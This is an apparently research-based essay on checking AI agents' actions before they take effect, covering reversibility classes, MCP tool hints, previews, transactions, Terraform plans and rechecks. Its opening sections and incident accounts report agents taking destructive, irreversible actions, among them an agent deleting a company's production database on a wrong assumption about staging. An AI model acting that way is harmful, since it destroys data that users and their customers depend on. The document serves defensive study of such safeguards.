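Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts conflict first on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed both. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also held separate disaster backups at another site. Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything. Both accounts may be fair, with Crane describing what a customer could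 see and Abdelwahab describing what Railway had.

A full recovery is less certain than the headlines suggest. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again. Tom's Hardware reports that the data was recovered "apparently in full", but in the message it reproduces, Crane says only that Railway recovered the data.

The reported times also vary. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days later. Both recovery times can be right if the hour is counted from when the chief executive stepped in and the two days from the deletion. The 30-hour outage looks like a misreading. In Crane's account, 30 hours is the time that had passed when he wrote, and his customers were working again by then, with large gaps in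 their records.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to one workspace or project also existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. The answer matters for deciding who was at fault, but it does not change the timing.

The deletion was irreversible for Crane and the agent, but Railway could restore the data. A customer could hardly have relied on that, because the employee who answered antjanlaban called the same kind of deletion permanent, and the thread records no recovery. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made by command, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Even a full recovery on Monday could not undo the disruption to the rental companies on Saturday morning.

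### Two other deletions

In another reported case, an agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The harm built up gradually, so stopping the agent partway would have saved some of the files. The agent deleted about 466 files a second on average, so someone who took ten seconds to stop it would still have lost more than 4,600. A verifier as slow as VeriCUA would have returned its result when the deletion was almost complete.

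In July 2026 an agent reportedly mistook a live database for a test one. The mistaken belief matters more in that case than speed, and it resembles the guess at PocketOS that a deletion would stay within staging. Checking afterward only whether the command had worked could have missed the error, because the command may have done exactly what the agent intended. A read-only lookup could have shown which database the agent was connected to, but that would have helped only before the command ran.

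## Which actions can be undone

Checking every action thoroughly before it runs would make an agent too slow to be useful. An agent may click, type and search dozens of times in one task. Many of those actions change nothing and many others are easy to reverse, so it makes sense to save careful checks for actions that are hard to undo. *Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) describes a computer-use agent that works this way. Before each action, the agent predicts whether the effect is reversible. It carries out reversible actions immediately but reconsiders irreversible ones first. Its training penalizes irreversible mistakes more than reversible ones.

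An agent that pauses before irreversible actions is only as safe as its ability to identify them. The agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume as though this were a routine repair. A rule to pause would have helped only if the agent, or the software around it, had recognised that the deletion was irreversible.

### What it takes to restore the earlier state

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exactly restoring what an action changed:

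- A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the full earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent that rewrites a paragraph in a private report can put the old paragraph back if the word processor keeps old versions, the agent has permission to edit the file, and nobody else has opened it since. Without a saved version, a log entry showing that the agent changed the paragraph at 10:42 helps only if it contains the old text. If a colleague has since added a page, restoring the whole saved file deletes that page, as Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in experiments.

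A refund is a form of compensation, a second action that makes up for the first without restoring the earlier state. The buyer cannot take the money back without the shop, which has already acted on the order. For the two boxes of printer paper, compensation might be a refund minus a return fee. This may be good enough if the buyer knows the fee in advance and accepts it. But the office may still have no paper on Friday, so the word "refundable" on the product page isn't enough to show that a refund would be adequate.

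Changes to access rights are harder to judge. Suppose an agent gives a contractor access to the wrong folder and withdraws it an hour later. The sharing settings are back to what they were, but the contractor may have read the files in the meantime. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and remove its own user's administrator rights. The earlier settings may be on record, but the user needs another administrator to restore them.

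Sending an email is the clearest example of an action that cannot be undone. The sender can delete their own copy, but the recipient still has the message and may have read it.

An agent may also fail to restore something even when it has permission to. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether computer-use agents could return applications to an earlier state. Even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had limited success. General-purpose models improved when explicitly prompted to recover, but none recovered completely. An action that a person could reverse quickly may therefore stay in place if the agent has to reverse it.

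### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn the three conditions into a scheme called Reversibility Classes. It labels each tool (a function that an agent can call, such as one that edits a file or sends a message). The examples below come from their list of tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
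| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Recording code changes in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known second action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
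| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Running a command that may overwrite database records | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Changes to access rights always belong in R3. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The scheme assumes that the tool works properly, so it covers an agent that asks to delete the wrong file but not a faulty tool that deletes a file nobody named.

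The same tool can belong in different classes depending on the inputs the agent gives it. A file-editing tool normally changes the file, but in preview mode it only displays the proposed edit. Each tool therefore starts with a class based on its broadest effect, and written rules lower the class for particular inputs. The first matching rule applies. If none matches, the tool keeps its starting class. A tool that isn't on the list counts as R4.

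A rule that treats a database query as harmless if it contains no word like "delete" will miss many other ways to change a database. Waghmare and Sufi recommend describing the safe form narrowly instead of looking for signs of danger. Even a narrow description can fail, because a query that starts with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call a function that changes something. An action's rating can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but the request can carry private information to an outside server. A session guard can therefore raise such a request to R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

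An action's class also depends on the surrounding system. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing an unsaved draft, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered a draft from a richer editor. Railway had two ways to delete a volume, and customers could cancel only deletions made through the dashboard, so a single label for "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of them.

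An organisation can sometimes lower an action's class by changing the system. If software saves a copy of a private file and confirms the save before the agent edits the file, the edit can move to R1. If the save fails, the original class applies. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of an action that discloses information.

### How tools describe themselves

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry of classes for 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 tools (62 percent) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, 115 in R4, the irreversible class, and 88 in the three classes between. They therefore classed more than half of the 203 tools that can change something as irreversible. These figures count tools rather than calls, and an agent may call some tools often and others never.

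The tools all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. MCP lets developers describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Software that runs agents can use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. A missing hint defaults to the cautious answer, so a tool with no hints counts as potentially destructive. The MCP project warns against trusting hints from unknown servers, because a tool marked read-only can still delete files.

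Even accurate hints leave out most of what matters for recovery, including who can reverse a change, how long they have to do it, and what reversing it would take. The "destructive" hint could apply both to a tool that moves a file to a recycle bin for 30 days and to one that erases it permanently.

To compare the hints with the registry, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that reach the outside world became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the others R1. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 (about a quarter) received a different class from the one in the registry, higher for 85 and lower for 33. The 118 include all 13 tools that the registry classes as R2, because no combination of hints produces R2.

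If software asks for approval before using any tool rated R2 or higher, switching from the registry to the hints would affect 61 tools. It would add an approval request for 41 of them and remove it for 20. Of those 20, 14 are irreversible according to the registry, and ten of these 14 have a read-only hint. The comparison can't show which label is right, because the registry's labels are drafts.

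### Half the ratings changed on review

Waghmare and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 registry entries. Sufi rated 148 tools and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

This review was not an independent test. Sufi is one of the scheme's authors, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Some of these proposals were mistaken. For example, the AI's proposed rating of R0 for a browser search tool did not account for the tool's ability to save its results to a file. The review therefore cannot show that the registry is right half the time, or how often two people working separately would agree.

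The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, which are rare in the registry and hard to judge. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match to about 74 percent.

Raters disagreed mostly about the three middle classes, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched, compared with 58 of 68 in R0 and R4. The written definitions seem to work at the extremes but leave too much open between them. According to Waghmare and Sufi, ratings differed partly because raters made different assumptions about who might have seen a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for the recovery failing. For example, if editing a shared calendar also sends everyone an alert, a rater can judge the edit alone, as the scheme recommends, or count the alert as a message that nobody can take back.

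R1 labels fared worst in the review, which kept only one of the 31 tools in that class and moved the other 30 to a higher one. R1 is also the only class where the suggested rules let an agent make a change before telling its user, so a wrong R1 label removes a check the action may have needed. Anyone relying on an R1 label has good reason to test the undo on their own system first.

### Other ways to sort actions

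In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) ask what happens when a user changes an agent's instructions while it is working. They sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, as they use the term, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as deleting a file after creating it. Compensable actions have a follow-up that makes the result acceptable under the new instructions, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions have no follow-up without intolerable drawbacks. The classes resemble those that database researchers developed in the 1980s for sagas, long transactions in which each step has a compensating step in case a later one fails.

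Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because no correction can make the recipient forget the first message. A correction solves nearly the whole problem if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but almost none of it if the email contained the company's salary list. No label based on the tool alone can be right for both emails, because the agent sends them with the same tool.

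Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. A low ratio is meant to indicate that changing course will be difficult, even if the agent plans well. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one that sends payments has a ratio of 0.95, even if it sends a payment on every task.

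A graded score can express that some actions are easier to undo than others. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent acts, a program searches these entries for steps that would undo the proposed action. An exact inverse gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the writer's confidence in the entry. An inverse with a condition, such as a time limit, gets the same weight if the condition currently holds and 0 if it doesn't. For compensation, the score also reflects what the user would lose:

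step score = *w* × (1 − loss)

Actions that use something up permanently or have effects outside the system score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose cancelling a flight has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.3 for the fee. The booking then scores about 0.67, below the threshold of 0.80, and POLAR blocks it. The numbers come from human judgment, so a score of 0.9 does not mean an undo works nine times in ten.

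Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks with six models and three types of business. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With the small model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but with the stronger Qwen3.5-27B it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Task scores don't directly measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and they can fall when it blocks an irreversible action that the customer asked for.

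### Predicting the effect of a click

A tool has a name and a list of inputs, but a computer-use agent sees only a button and has to predict what clicking it will do. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models predict the effects of actions on live websites. Its dataset contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites, and each action has one of three labels.

SAFE actions have only trivial effects, such as opening a page or typing a review without submitting it. LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart. HIGH actions, such as posting a review, deleting an account or sending an email, have significant or irreversible consequences or may affect other people. The labels therefore depend on how much harm an action could do and to whom, as well as on whether it can be undone.

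Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each website looking for actions that changed something. They filled in forms where necessary, then recorded and labeled each action. Three reviewers checked the labels. Sometimes an annotator could not tell what a button did without pressing it. Zheng and colleagues allowed annotators to press the button only when the label depended on it, and let them revise the label after seeing the result. An agent using an unfamiliar website has the same problem, but it learns what the button does only after the action has taken effect.

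The models of early 2025 did poorly. The best of them chose the right label about 60 percent of the time when given the page, the proposed action and the definitions. OpenAI's o3 recognised between 26 and 51 percent of the HIGH actions, depending on the group of websites and on whether it received a screenshot or a text description of the page. GPT-4o-mini recognised more of them, but it also mislabelled most LOW actions when it worked from screenshots. Models could also be too cautious, often labelling a "Checkout" button HIGH when it only led to another page. They did the same with the early pages of a passport application, where the real risk is in the final Submit button.

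Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 37 to 80 percent, and the share of HIGH actions it recognised rose from 20 to 76 percent. It recognised 90 percent of HIGH actions on new websites of a familiar type, but only 67 percent on social and entertainment sites, which the training data excluded.

WebGuard's percentages measure how often a system identifies HIGH actions, which deserve a closer look, rather than how often it catches mistakes. A perfect classifier would label every order an agent places HIGH, even though most of those orders may be correct.

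*OSGuard* (2026) tested how well newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could classify an agent's actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The most balanced model scored 0.76 out of 1 on unsafe actions, a measure that combines the share of unsafe actions it found with the share of its warnings that were right. On a harder set of runs with added risks, no model averaged above 0.48 across the three labels. These results can't be compared directly with WebGuard's because the labels differ, and stronger models have appeared since, but the problem was clearly not solved in mid-2026.

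Agents also don't reliably act on such judgments in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 frontier models on a set of tasks, some of which an agent should decline or abandon. In some runs, the agent announced that it was refusing the task only after it had taken an irreversible action.

### Learning from experience what cannot be undone

Before language-model agents existed, reinforcement learning researchers tried to train software to discover irreversible actions through experience. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and then return to their starting position. Before each action, the part of the system responsible for returning estimates whether the robot could still get back. If the estimate is too low, that part takes over and the action doesn't run. In a small test world, a stricter threshold reduced manual resets by 78 percent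 without lengthening training. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) uses the order of events instead. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A dropped glass is always whole before it is broken, while a ball can be at table height both before and after it hits the floor. If one event always comes before another, the change between them is probably irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the method compares only events that occur close together, so it can miss slow reversals. All this learning also requires many attempts. Mistakes are harmless in a simulation, but an agent can't learn about email this way in a live mailbox.

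### Reversible actions can still do serious harm

Reversibility does not measure how bad a mistake is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, noticed this when designing penalties for simulated agents. If an agent pays a penalty for making the earlier state impossible to reach, it pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After the first vase, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with a penalty based on how many possibilities an action closes off:

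penalty = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0)

Here *c* is the current state, *b* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and *R* measures how easily the agent can reach *s* from each. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. But the formula gives every state equal weight, so the penalty would be the same for breaking a cheap vase as for breaking a priceless one.

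A reversible action can also cause damage before anyone reverses it. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which classifies the effects of actions in phone apps, discusses a user who turns off a garden watering system remotely and can't easily confirm that it worked. The user can turn the system back on with one tap, but if an agent turns it off by mistake at the start of a three-week holiday, the plants may be dead by the end. The recovery at PocketOS also came after the disruption.

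A late check therefore has to happen before the harm becomes permanent, which may be long before the undo option expires. For the garden, that might be within a few days in summer. If an agent switches off the alarms on a hospital ward, it might be within a few minutes, even though the alarms are just as easy to switch back on. Conversely, some irreversible actions hardly matter, such as sending the same thank-you note twice.

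*From Interaction to Impact* therefore lists reversibility separately from effects on other people and long-term effects. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity. The hospital alarm shows why reversibility and severity should be assessed separately. Even if its switch met all three conditions for exact restoration, a patient could still die if an agent acted first and notified someone afterwards.

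## Seeing the result before the action is committed

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database expected the deletion to affect only the staging environment. A list of what the command would remove, shown before it ran, could have shown that this was wrong.

A verifier can judge an outcome in advance if four conditions hold:

- The verifier can read the part of the world that the action will change.
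- The effect follows predictably from that state and the action.
- Preparing the action is a separate step from committing it.
- Someone can say beforehand what the right result is.

A transfer between two accounts of the same customer usually meets all four conditions. The bank shows both balances, simple arithmetic gives the new ones, a review page appears before the transfer goes through, and the customer knows the amount. A letter to an angry client fails the second condition because the writer cannot work out how the client will respond, even though they can read the draft and hold it back.

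These conditions require less than a test suite does, since nobody has to reset anything or run the action many times, but they still require an expected result.

### Reading a Terraform plan

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, meets the first three conditions better than most software. An engineer writes a configuration listing the servers, databases and storage that should exist, and Terraform changes the actual cloud resources to match it. It can first produce a plan without changing any resources. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the resources, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the actions that would make the two agree.

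Suppose an agent is tidying up the configuration of a car rental company and renames the database from `main` to `bookings`. This looks like a cosmetic change. A shortened plan for it would read:

```
- aws_db_instance.main        will be destroyed
+ aws_db_instance.bookings    will be created

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform identifies each resource by its address, which here consists of a type and a name. HashiCorp explains that renaming a resource therefore makes Terraform plan to destroy the object at the old address and create another at the new one. Applying this plan deletes the live database and creates an empty one. IBM warns that moving a resource to another part of the configuration without declaring the move in Terraform can similarly cause downtime or data loss.

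The remedy is a four-line `moved` block, described in HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, that gives the old and new addresses. With that block, Terraform keeps the database and changes only the name in its own records.

The first plan accurately describes what Terraform will do, and it would suit an engineer who wanted to replace the database. It is wrong only because this engineer wanted to keep the data. HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* addresses this by stating in advance that the plan should show a "moved" action and no creation or destruction. If someone writes down "nothing will be destroyed" before looking at the plan, a simple program can compare the two. Otherwise, a tired reviewer has to notice one minus sign in what may be several hundred lines.

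A plan also leaves things out. It marks some values as unknown because they don't exist until Terraform acts, such as the network address that the cloud provider will assign to a new database. Mintlify's *execution plans*, a copy of part of Terraform's documentation, says that any value the plan does state must appear unchanged in the result, so a reviewer can rely on those values. The plan also omits anything Terraform doesn't manage. If the booking website's settings are kept elsewhere, the plan won't show that the website is about to lose its database.

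Many other tools offer a dry run, a mode that reports what a command would do without doing it. The report is reliable only if the dry run goes through the same steps as the real command. A dry run that only lists the files matching a pattern may not show that the agent lacks permission to delete half of them.

### Differences, drafts and order summaries

A diff compares the proposed version of a document with the current one and marks the lines that would be removed or added. If the lines in a file have moved and an agent is about to overwrite the wrong ones, a diff makes the error fairly obvious because it marks those lines with minus signs. A diff also shows changes that nobody requested, which checks written for one specific task tend to miss. But it doesn't show effects outside the document. If a website takes its prices from a spreadsheet, the diff shows the changed cell but not that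 customers will see a new price.

A draft email shows nearly everything the sender controls: the recipients, the subject, the text and the attachments. It doesn't show who will receive an email sent to a group address. An agent may mistake "team" for the address of six colleagues when it reaches the whole company.

For the two boxes of printer paper, the preview is the shop's order summary, which lists the goods, the total and the delivery address. The summary would show the old office address, and a colleague who remembers the move would probably stop the order. The summary cannot show whether the warehouse will pack the right boxes or if they will arrive by Friday.

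A verifier does better to check the shop's summary, or the draft that the mail program is about to send, than the agent's own account. If the agent misread the address on the order, its account may repeat the mistake and so match the instruction even though the order is wrong.

### Inside an open transaction

A database transaction offers a stronger preview than a Terraform plan, which only calculates what would happen. A transaction groups actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. Inside one, an agent can make a change, read the real result before other users can see it, and still undo it. Suppose the agent has to delete 12 test bookings. It opens a transaction, runs the deletion and counts the remaining rows. If 4,800 are missing, it aborts the transaction and the database restores the rows.

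In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) explains how a database can undo a transaction's changes. The system logs the old and new values for each change, and can go back through the log to restore the old values. A database already needs this machinery to recover from crashes and other failures, so letting a program abort a transaction whenever the data "looks bad", as Gray puts it, requires no extra machinery.

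The system usually locks the records that a transaction has changed, so nobody else can change them until it ends. Gray was writing about banks and airlines whose transactions lasted a second or two. A language model may spend ten seconds on a single decision, and a person asked to approve the result may be away. Keeping a transaction open that long is reasonable in a private database but could bring a busy booking system to a halt.

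The larger limit is that some actions can't be undone. Gray calls these actions "real" and gives the examples of cash dispensers and airplane wings. A database can erase its record of a withdrawal, but it can't pull the banknotes back into the machine. So the system must write a real action to the log while the transaction is open and perform it only after the commit. Each deferred action has an identifier so that the system doesn't pay out the same cash twice if it restarts after a crash.

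Researchers who study crash recovery ran into the same difficulty. Their programs save their state at intervals and restart from a saved state after a failure. But restarting doesn't undo output that has already been sent, so a customer may hold money that the restarted program has no record of paying. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Before a system releases any output, it must make sure that it could recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards, and doing so delays every message to the outside.

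Both solutions delay outside effects until the internal changes are final. They guard against crashes and unfinished work, not wrong decisions, but the same ordering gives an agent time to check its work. If the agent has to cancel 12 bookings and notify the customers, it can make the cancellations in an open transaction, confirm that they are the right 12, and send the emails last. If it emailed each customer as it went, it could write to several of the wrong people before anyone checked the cancellations.

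*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) applies the idea to software that runs agents. Reversible changes go through a buffer, which holds them in memory until the software commits or discards them. Any write that bypasses the buffer counts as irreversible, even if it only changes a file. This rule is convenient because the software only has to check whether a write went through the buffer.

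Holding back outside effects stops working when the next step depends on an answer from outside. Gray's example is a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, and the travel agent may need the airline's confirmation before choosing the hotel dates. By the time the whole trip is ready for review, parts of it are already binding, and the travel agent can only cancel them with further transactions.

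### Rehearsing on a copy

In a rehearsal, the agent carries out the whole task in a place where mistakes do no harm. Coding agents use tests this way. Because the tests run the software, they can reveal errors that no summary would show.

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) adds rehearsal to an agent that learns routines. When the agent completes a task for the first time, PreAct turns the run into a small program that can repeat the clicks and typing without a language model. Before each action, the program checks that an expected element is on the screen. If the element is missing, the ordinary agent takes over.

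These step checks can be shallow. One of Li's programs adds a contact to a phone. It checks that the first name has been entered by looking for the "Last name" field, which can be on the screen even if the first name is blank. Li found that a program of this kind could fill in the form, press Save and report success even though no contact had been saved.

PreAct therefore tests every new program before storing it. It resets the phone or computer to its starting state, runs the program from the beginning, and uses the benchmark's own checker to determine whether the task is complete. To measure the benefit, Li had the agent attempt a set of tasks twice, with the stored programs available the second time. The table gives the average change in the number of tasks solved on the second attempt.

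| Test environment | Tasks | With rehearsal | Without rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (online shop administration) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

The task sets are small, but the results point in the same direction in all three. Results on the web tasks fell even with rehearsal, because rehearsal rejected about 83 percent of the web programs and left the agent with nothing to run on those tasks. When Li let the ordinary agent attempt them from scratch, the loss shrank to one task.

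All of this depends on the reset, because the rehearsal performs the task a second time. Outside a benchmark, both runs have real effects, so an email is sent twice or a customer's card is charged twice. Li acknowledges this and suggests three replacements for such tasks: a read-only check of the end state, a dry run in a sandbox, or a transaction that the system can roll back. The read-only check happens after the action is committed. The dry run would need a simulated mail service and the rollback would need a bank that takes part in the transaction, neither of which an ordinary user has.

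PreAct's rehearsal also begins only after the agent has completed the task once, so it protects later runs but not the first.

An agent can rehearse an action on a copy of the system before the first live run, if someone maintains one, but the rehearsal shows only what happens to the copy. If the staging database holds 200 invented customers, a rehearsed mailing won't show that the live one would go to 40,000 people, including some who asked the company never to contact them again. The copy must also be isolated from the live data, unlike the staging environment at PocketOS.

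### Predicting the next screen

Where no plan, transaction or copy exists, a world model can still estimate the result of an action. It predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and a proposed action. For a computer-use agent, this usually means predicting the next screen.

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a world model on recordings of agents using Microsoft Office. Given a screenshot and a candidate action, the model describes in words what will change, then generates an image of the resulting screen. The agent can simulate several actions this way, compare the predicted screens and execute the most promising action. Guan and colleagues report better decisions across a range of Office tasks without changing the agent.

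The approach began on the web. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes an early system, WMA, by Chae and colleagues, which predicted in plain language how a web page would respond. It also describes a successor, WebWorld, whose developers trained a simulator of the open web on more than a million interactions. *SeerGuard*'s own system works on phones. It screens the user's instruction, then predicts the consequences of each action so that it can intervene before an unsafe action runs.

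Other systems predict the next screen as a sketch, a full image, or the code that would draw it. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) argues that drawing the whole screen wastes computation, because choosing an action requires much less detail. Its model predicts only the information that matters for the choice, in its internal numerical form. This may well make the agent more efficient, but it is less useful for verification, because a person cannot look at the numbers and see that the agent is about to delete the wrong file.

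Predictions are a different kind of evidence from everything above. A shop's order summary contains the price the shop intends to charge, while a predicted order page contains a plausible price generated by the model. Li points out that a learned world model can invent transitions, with no way to check them against the live environment. In the Terraform rename example, a model that has been trained on thousands of harmless renames might well predict another one, while Terraform's plan shows that the database would be destroyed, because it is based on a comparison of the actual records.

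Errors also accumulate over several predicted steps, just as they do over a long task. A model that predicts 95 percent of screens correctly, with independent errors, gets ten in a row right only about 60 percent of the time. Average accuracy on ordinary screens is also weak evidence of accuracy on the rare destructive ones. Guan and colleagues report better choices on Office tasks, but this doesn't establish that the model would foresee an unusual deletion.

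*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes prediction as particularly useful when an agent calls outside tools, because each call changes a hidden state that the agent cannot observe directly. Wrong predictions are also hardest to notice there. An agent should probably give more weight to predictions of harm than to predictions of safety. If the model predicts that a click will delete an account, the agent has a good reason to stop and look, but a predicted harmless page is only a weak reason to go ahead with something irreversible.

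### When the check goes out of date

Even an accurate preview reflects only the state of the system when the preview was made. An engineer may approve a Terraform plan on Monday and apply it on Tuesday, after a colleague has changed the same database. HashiCorp warns that such changes can alter the plan's real effect and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. An engineer can also save a plan to a file. According to HashiCorp, Terraform makes only the listed changes when it applies a saved plan, so the executed changes match the approved ones.

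On a web page the gap is seconds instead of a day, but more can happen in it. The page can keep changing after the agent takes a screenshot, while it decides where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent meant to click. The paper studies the problem mainly as a security weakness, but it can also happen without an attacker, as it does on the Forbes page.

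They define the failure precisely. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the state of the page when the agent looks and *s*<sub>u</sub> its state when the action arrives. The same action *a* goes wrong if

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>)

where Bind gives the button or value that the action refers to in each state. A page can therefore change a great deal without causing harm, as long as the action still refers to the same thing.

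Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Seven of the agents clicked the wrong thing when the layout shifted. The other three didn't, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. But all ten failed when a value changed. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price was $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked, while the Buy button stayed in the same place.

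The proposed remedy is to check the page again just before the click. While the model is thinking, a small program in the browser records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. The program checks this record when the click is ready. If nothing has changed, the click goes ahead. Otherwise the program cancels it and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this recheck to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent made the error in every case without the recheck and in none with it. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference. The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

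The test counts only whether the wrong action happened, so an agent that cancels its click gets full credit without finishing the task. All 14 cases were also built or chosen because something relevant changes, so they can't be used to measure the false alarm rate. Jiang and colleagues say that refreshing advertisements and other harmless updates do trigger the program, which could cancel many clicks on a busy shopping site. The program also monitors only the page in the browser, so it can't record a price rise that is in the shop's database but not yet on the screen.

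*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared three alternatives to cancelling an action when something changes: carry on with the original action, ask the model again using a new screenshot, or keep the decision and update only its details, such as where to click. The main task was to click a balloon that moves while the model is thinking. The table shows successes out of 100 with Qwen3.8-27B.

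| What happens while the model is deciding | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays put | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code is replaced once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Asking the agent again can turn a success into a failure, because it takes several more seconds to think and the balloon keeps moving. Updating the position takes about a thousandth of a second. But Chen and Wang wrote the updates separately for each task, and an update helps only if the same action is still right. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reverses and the agent needs to make a new decision. The $700 ticket also needs a new decision. Quietly updating the price in the order would be the worst response, because it would remove the only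 sign that the purchase no longer meets the instruction.

A recheck must also use accurate, current evidence from the live target. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 26.3 percent of the failures it examined to screen evidence that did not exist, was out of date, or did not belong to the live target. One desktop agent's tool always reported a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size, so checking again with that tool would repeat the error.

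Even a fast recheck leaves a gap before the action. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between their final check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of thinking beforehand. Closing the gap completely requires combining the check and the action into one operation. They propose that browsers let an agent submit a click together with a precondition, such as the identity of the button, and refuse the click if the precondition no longer holds. A shop could similarly accept an order for a ticket "at no more than $600". If the price has risen, the shop rejects the order and tells the agent why, instead of the purchase going through unnoticed at the higher price. This works only for conditions that someone has attached to the action, and only if the shop or browser enforces them.

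## Checking a proposed action with fixed rules or a second model

A shop that refuses any order above $600 applies a fixed rule to a proposed action. Whoever runs an agent can also apply fixed rules in the software that passes on the agent's actions, without needing shops or browsers to cooperate. For example, the software can check that a file exists before the agent edits it. No simple program can decide whether an action suits the user's task, so developers increasingly use a second language model to judge this.

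### Three checks on a shell command

A shell command is a line of text that tells a computer which program to run and how. In `grep --count refund notes.txt`, the program is `grep`, the option `--count` makes it count matching lines, `refund` is the word to look for, and `notes.txt` is the file to search.

Althoubi built a verifier that makes three checks before a shell command runs. First, it has the shell parse the command without executing it, which exposes errors such as a missing quotation mark. It then checks that the program is on the machine and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text.

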